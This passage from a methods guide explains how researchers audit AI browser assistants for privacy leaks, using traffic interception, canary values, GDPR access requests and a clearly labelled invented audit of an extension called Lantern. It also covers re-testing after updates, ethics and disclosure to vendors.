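Mitmproxy can intercept traffic only if the software accepts the auditor's certificate. Some desktop apps and browser components use certificate pinning, which means they accept only certificates chosen in advance. They may refuse to connect through the proxy, and the auditor will then see a failed request instead of the data.

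Chromium and Firefox can write their encryption keys to a file on the auditor's computer. With these keys, the auditor can decrypt recorded traffic without replacing any certificate, so certificate pinning does not prevent this. The auditor can also record data inside the browser before it is encrypted, as *Penny for Your Prompts* did for scripts on web pages.

Neither method helps if the vendor's code has separately encrypted the contents, but the size of a request may still indicate whether the assistant sent the whole page. An auditor could make two copies of a page, one with an extra 200 kilobytes of random text, and ask the same question on both. If the upload grows by about 200 kilobytes, the assistant is probably sending the whole page. If it does not grow, the assistant may have sent an extract, or only the page's address so that a server could fetch the page.

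Auditors can narrow down the possible recipients of data by checking the content security policy that many websites publish, which tells the browser which outside domains a page may use. *Penny for Your Prompts* reports that the policy for You.com named 66 third-party domains, QuillBot's named 57 and Claude's named 56. A listed domain may never receive any data, so the list is only a guide to where to look.

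Every session should also include a value that the auditor knows will leave the browser, such as a unique string (a canary) typed into the chat. If the search does not find it, the measurement has failed, and the session cannot be used as evidence that nothing leaked. The auditor should also run a few sessions without the proxy to check whether interception changes how the assistant behaves.

### Access requests as a view of the server

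Intercepting traffic, however complete, cannot show what happens to data after it reaches the vendor's server. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay and pricing, describes legal access requests as a way for outside auditors to obtain records from systems they cannot access. People in the EU and UK can ask for their personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. They can get a narrower set in a machine-readable format under Article 20.

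Article 20 of the GDPR covers data that the person provided, which generally excludes the company's own conclusions about them. A "download my data" button may return only this data, so an auditor studying profiling should make an explicit Article 15 request and ask for inferences and recipients.

Access requests have revealed profiles that users could not otherwise see. Amazon had no page showing the interests it had inferred, but Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found them in a file that Amazon supplied on request. Another file listed advertisers whose target audience included the user. The finding that Siri created no labels is less certain, because the researchers had to rely on Apple's search of its own records.

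The auditor can use canaries to check such replies. If an assistant mentions the invented village but the vendor's file does not, the file is incomplete. The auditor can then calculate the share of recovered facts that appear in the file. If that share is low, the absence of other data from the file would be weak evidence that the vendor does not hold it.

A company normally has a month to reply to a request and can take two more in complex cases, so the auditor has to plan the requests around the deletion tests. Only a real person has this legal right, so the researcher who opened the account should make the request honestly. The vendor may ask for proof of identity, and the researcher's documents will not match the persona.

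Real users can donate their own files, as the 80 ChatGPT users in the study by Dash and colleagues did. Their accounts contain ordinary conversations that no test account can imitate well. But researchers cannot randomly assign real users to the told and never-told groups, so donated files are better for describing what a vendor stores than for proving what caused an answer.

### A worked example

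**All names and numbers in this example are invented.** Lantern is a browser extension with a side panel, free accounts and a memory feature that is on by default. Its maker promises that Lantern reads pages only when the user asks, shares page content only with its model provider, and erases deleted memories within 30 days.

The auditors open 60 accounts and randomly divide them into three groups of 20, each split equally between Ohio and Ireland. The told group and the deletion group visit five mock pages behind a login. The pages reveal that the user is vegetarian, has expensive tastes and lives in an invented village, which is different for each account. The never-told group visits similar pages without these facts.

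On each page, the auditors wait ten minutes without touching Lantern. They then ask a question that the visible paragraph answers. Two weeks later, they question the told and never-told groups on different computers. The deletion group deletes all its chats and memories, and the auditors question it 45 days later.

Before starting, the auditors decide that one verified canary in the wrong place will count as a leak. They also plan three statistical comparisons, corrected with Holm's method: whether Lantern suggests a vegetarian dinner, whether it suggests a hotel costing more than $300 a night, and whether it mentions diet in reply to a currency question.

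| Stage | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Capture, without a request | No canaries sent in 200 page visits | No evidence of idle collection |
| Capture, after a question | 600 of 800 unneeded canaries sent (75%) | Lantern collects more than the question needs |
| Recipients | An analytics company received page titles from all 20 Ohio accounts and none of the 20 Irish ones | Leak |
| Linkage to identity | The company could tie all 20 to a hashed email through a shared cookie | Linked to identity |
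| Storage | 13 of 20 told accounts recovered the village, against 0 of 20 never-told | Stored beyond the conversation |
| Inference | Expensive hotel for 11 of 20 told accounts, against 9 of 20 | Unresolved |
| Effect on answers | Vegetarian dinner for 16 of 20, against 8 of 20 | Promising but unconfirmed |
| Disclosure by agents | Lantern has no agent | Not applicable |
| Visibility | The memory page listed 9 of the 13 recovered villages (69%) | Incomplete |
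| Deletion | 2 of 20 accounts still recovered the village | Deletion failed |
| Match with policy | Results contradicted 2 of 3 promises | Two broken promises |

The capture figures come from the 40 accounts in the told and deletion groups. Answering the question on each page required only the canary in the visible paragraph, so the other four were unneeded. Of those four, Lantern always sent the ones in the title, the address and the off-screen paragraph, but never the one in the unsubmitted form entry.

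The auditors accepted cookies in Ohio and refused them in Ireland, so either the region or the refusal could explain why the Irish titles did not leak. They then open five more Ohio accounts and refuse cookies. No titles leak from these accounts, which suggests that refusing cookies prevented the leak in Ireland.

The vegetarian result has a p-value of 0.022. With three planned comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 ÷ 3, or 0.017, so the result narrowly misses the threshold. The auditors repeat the dinner test with 40 new accounts in each group before concluding that Lantern personalises recipes. This time they find 31 vegetarian suggestions against 17. That gives a p-value of about 0.003 in a single planned test, which is good evidence that the stored diet affects the answers.

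The hotel test found a difference of ten percentage points (p = 0.75). This does not show that Lantern ignores signs of wealth, because with 20 accounts per group, the data are compatible with anything from a 21-point effect in the opposite direction to a 41-point effect in the expected one. On the currency question, Lantern mentioned diet to only one told account and no never-told accounts, so the auditors have no reason for concern there.

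After deletion, two of 20 accounts still named their own invented village, on a computer that had never stored it, so chance is not a plausible explanation. A conventional test would make this result look weak, because two of 20 against none of 20 gives a p-value of 0.49. Lantern recovered only 13 of 20 villages when nobody had deleted anything, so the deletion failure rate among facts it could recall may be nearer two in 13.

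One of those two accounts is Irish, and its access file contains the village in a summary of an old chat. The auditors can now tell Lantern's maker where to look. They would report that Lantern does not appear to monitor people's browsing while it is idle, but that it sends too much of a page, leaks titles to an analytics company and sometimes keeps data that users have deleted. They could not determine whether Lantern's server sends data to anyone else.

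### Repeating the audit after updates

An audit describes a product only as it was on the test dates. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same method on four Google labels in spring 2023 and summer 2024. Accuracy fell from 80 per cent to 20 per cent (25 in the paper's table), and the average time for a label to change rose from about five days to 16. A waiting period based on the 2023 figures would have been too short a year later.

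Auditors should keep a short core test, perhaps ten web pages and a fixed set of questions, and run it after every new version of the extension or browser. They should also run it monthly, because a vendor can change the model, the memory system or the recipients of the data without updating anything on the user's computer.

If the auditor spends one week testing the accounts that gave the assistant personal details and the next week testing the accounts that didn't, the effects of an update to the assistant between the two weeks could look like personalisation. Alternating between the groups each day prevents this.

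### Private accounts and the people in them

Vekaria and colleagues asked their university's ethics board to review the use of their own private accounts, and the board granted an exemption because this use did not count as research on human subjects. The exemption satisfies the formal requirement for ethics review, but an email thread or a Slack channel also contains messages from people who never agreed to take part.

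Mock websites avoid most of this problem, and auditors can plant canaries in them freely. Mock sites cannot entirely replace real ones, because an assistant may recognise a bank's or hospital's domain and treat it differently. To test real email and chat services, researchers can open new accounts and write only to each other. Health portals are harder to test because researchers should not invent a patient at a real clinic, but they could use a real record that contains only something minor.

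The decrypted recordings also need protection. In their guide to repeating the audit, Vekaria and colleagues recommend using a new Chrome profile and removing the mitmproxy certificate after the experiment.

Opening many test accounts also burdens vendors and may break their terms. Vekaria and colleagues opened at most one account per assistant per day, and at most 12 in total. The invented audit of Lantern needs 145 accounts, so limiting the number for ethical reasons would weaken its statistics. Auditors could ask the vendor for permission, though the vendor could then treat the accounts differently. Recruiting volunteers is slower but avoids that problem.

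### Telling the vendor and publishing the results

Auditors should normally finish measuring before they contact the vendor, but they should immediately report any leak that is currently exposing people's private data. A useful report includes the product version, the time, the steps and the canary, so that the vendor's engineers can find the request in their own logs.

Studies differ in whether they report their findings to the companies before publication. Ukani and colleagues reported their main findings at least 90 days before publication. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues did not contact the companies, because their privacy policies already acknowledged profiling. That is reasonable for the profiling itself, but it might still have been useful to tell Google that it was labelling unused accounts as homeowners.

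Reporting a leak to a platform does not guarantee that the platform will fix it. During the disclosure process for *Penny for Your Prompts*, four platforms passed the report to the appropriate teams, two acknowledged it and one fixed the leak. Auditors should test again before publishing and include both results with their dates. If they include only the later result, readers will not learn that earlier users were exposed.

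To let others repeat the work, auditors should publish:

- the plan, dated before the first run, with any later changes
- product versions, test dates, regions, account types and settings
- the test pages, the prompts and the analysis code
- the result of every run, including failures and null results
- dated copies of the policies and labels they compared with the results.

Vekaria and colleagues released captured traffic, a program that turns it into spreadsheets, and instructions for using two public lists that identify trackers and their owners. Ukani and colleagues planned to release their test pages and data. They also reported that five of their 15 measurements found no problems. Readers need such null results to tell whether a study found three faults in three tests or in 300.

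Raw traffic from private accounts should stay private, because it can contain login cookies as well as messages. Traffic from mock sites is safe to publish once the auditor has closed the accounts and removed any credentials. The auditor should publish the list of canaries only after the final deletion test. Once the invented village is on the public web, an assistant could find it there, so the next audit will need a new one.
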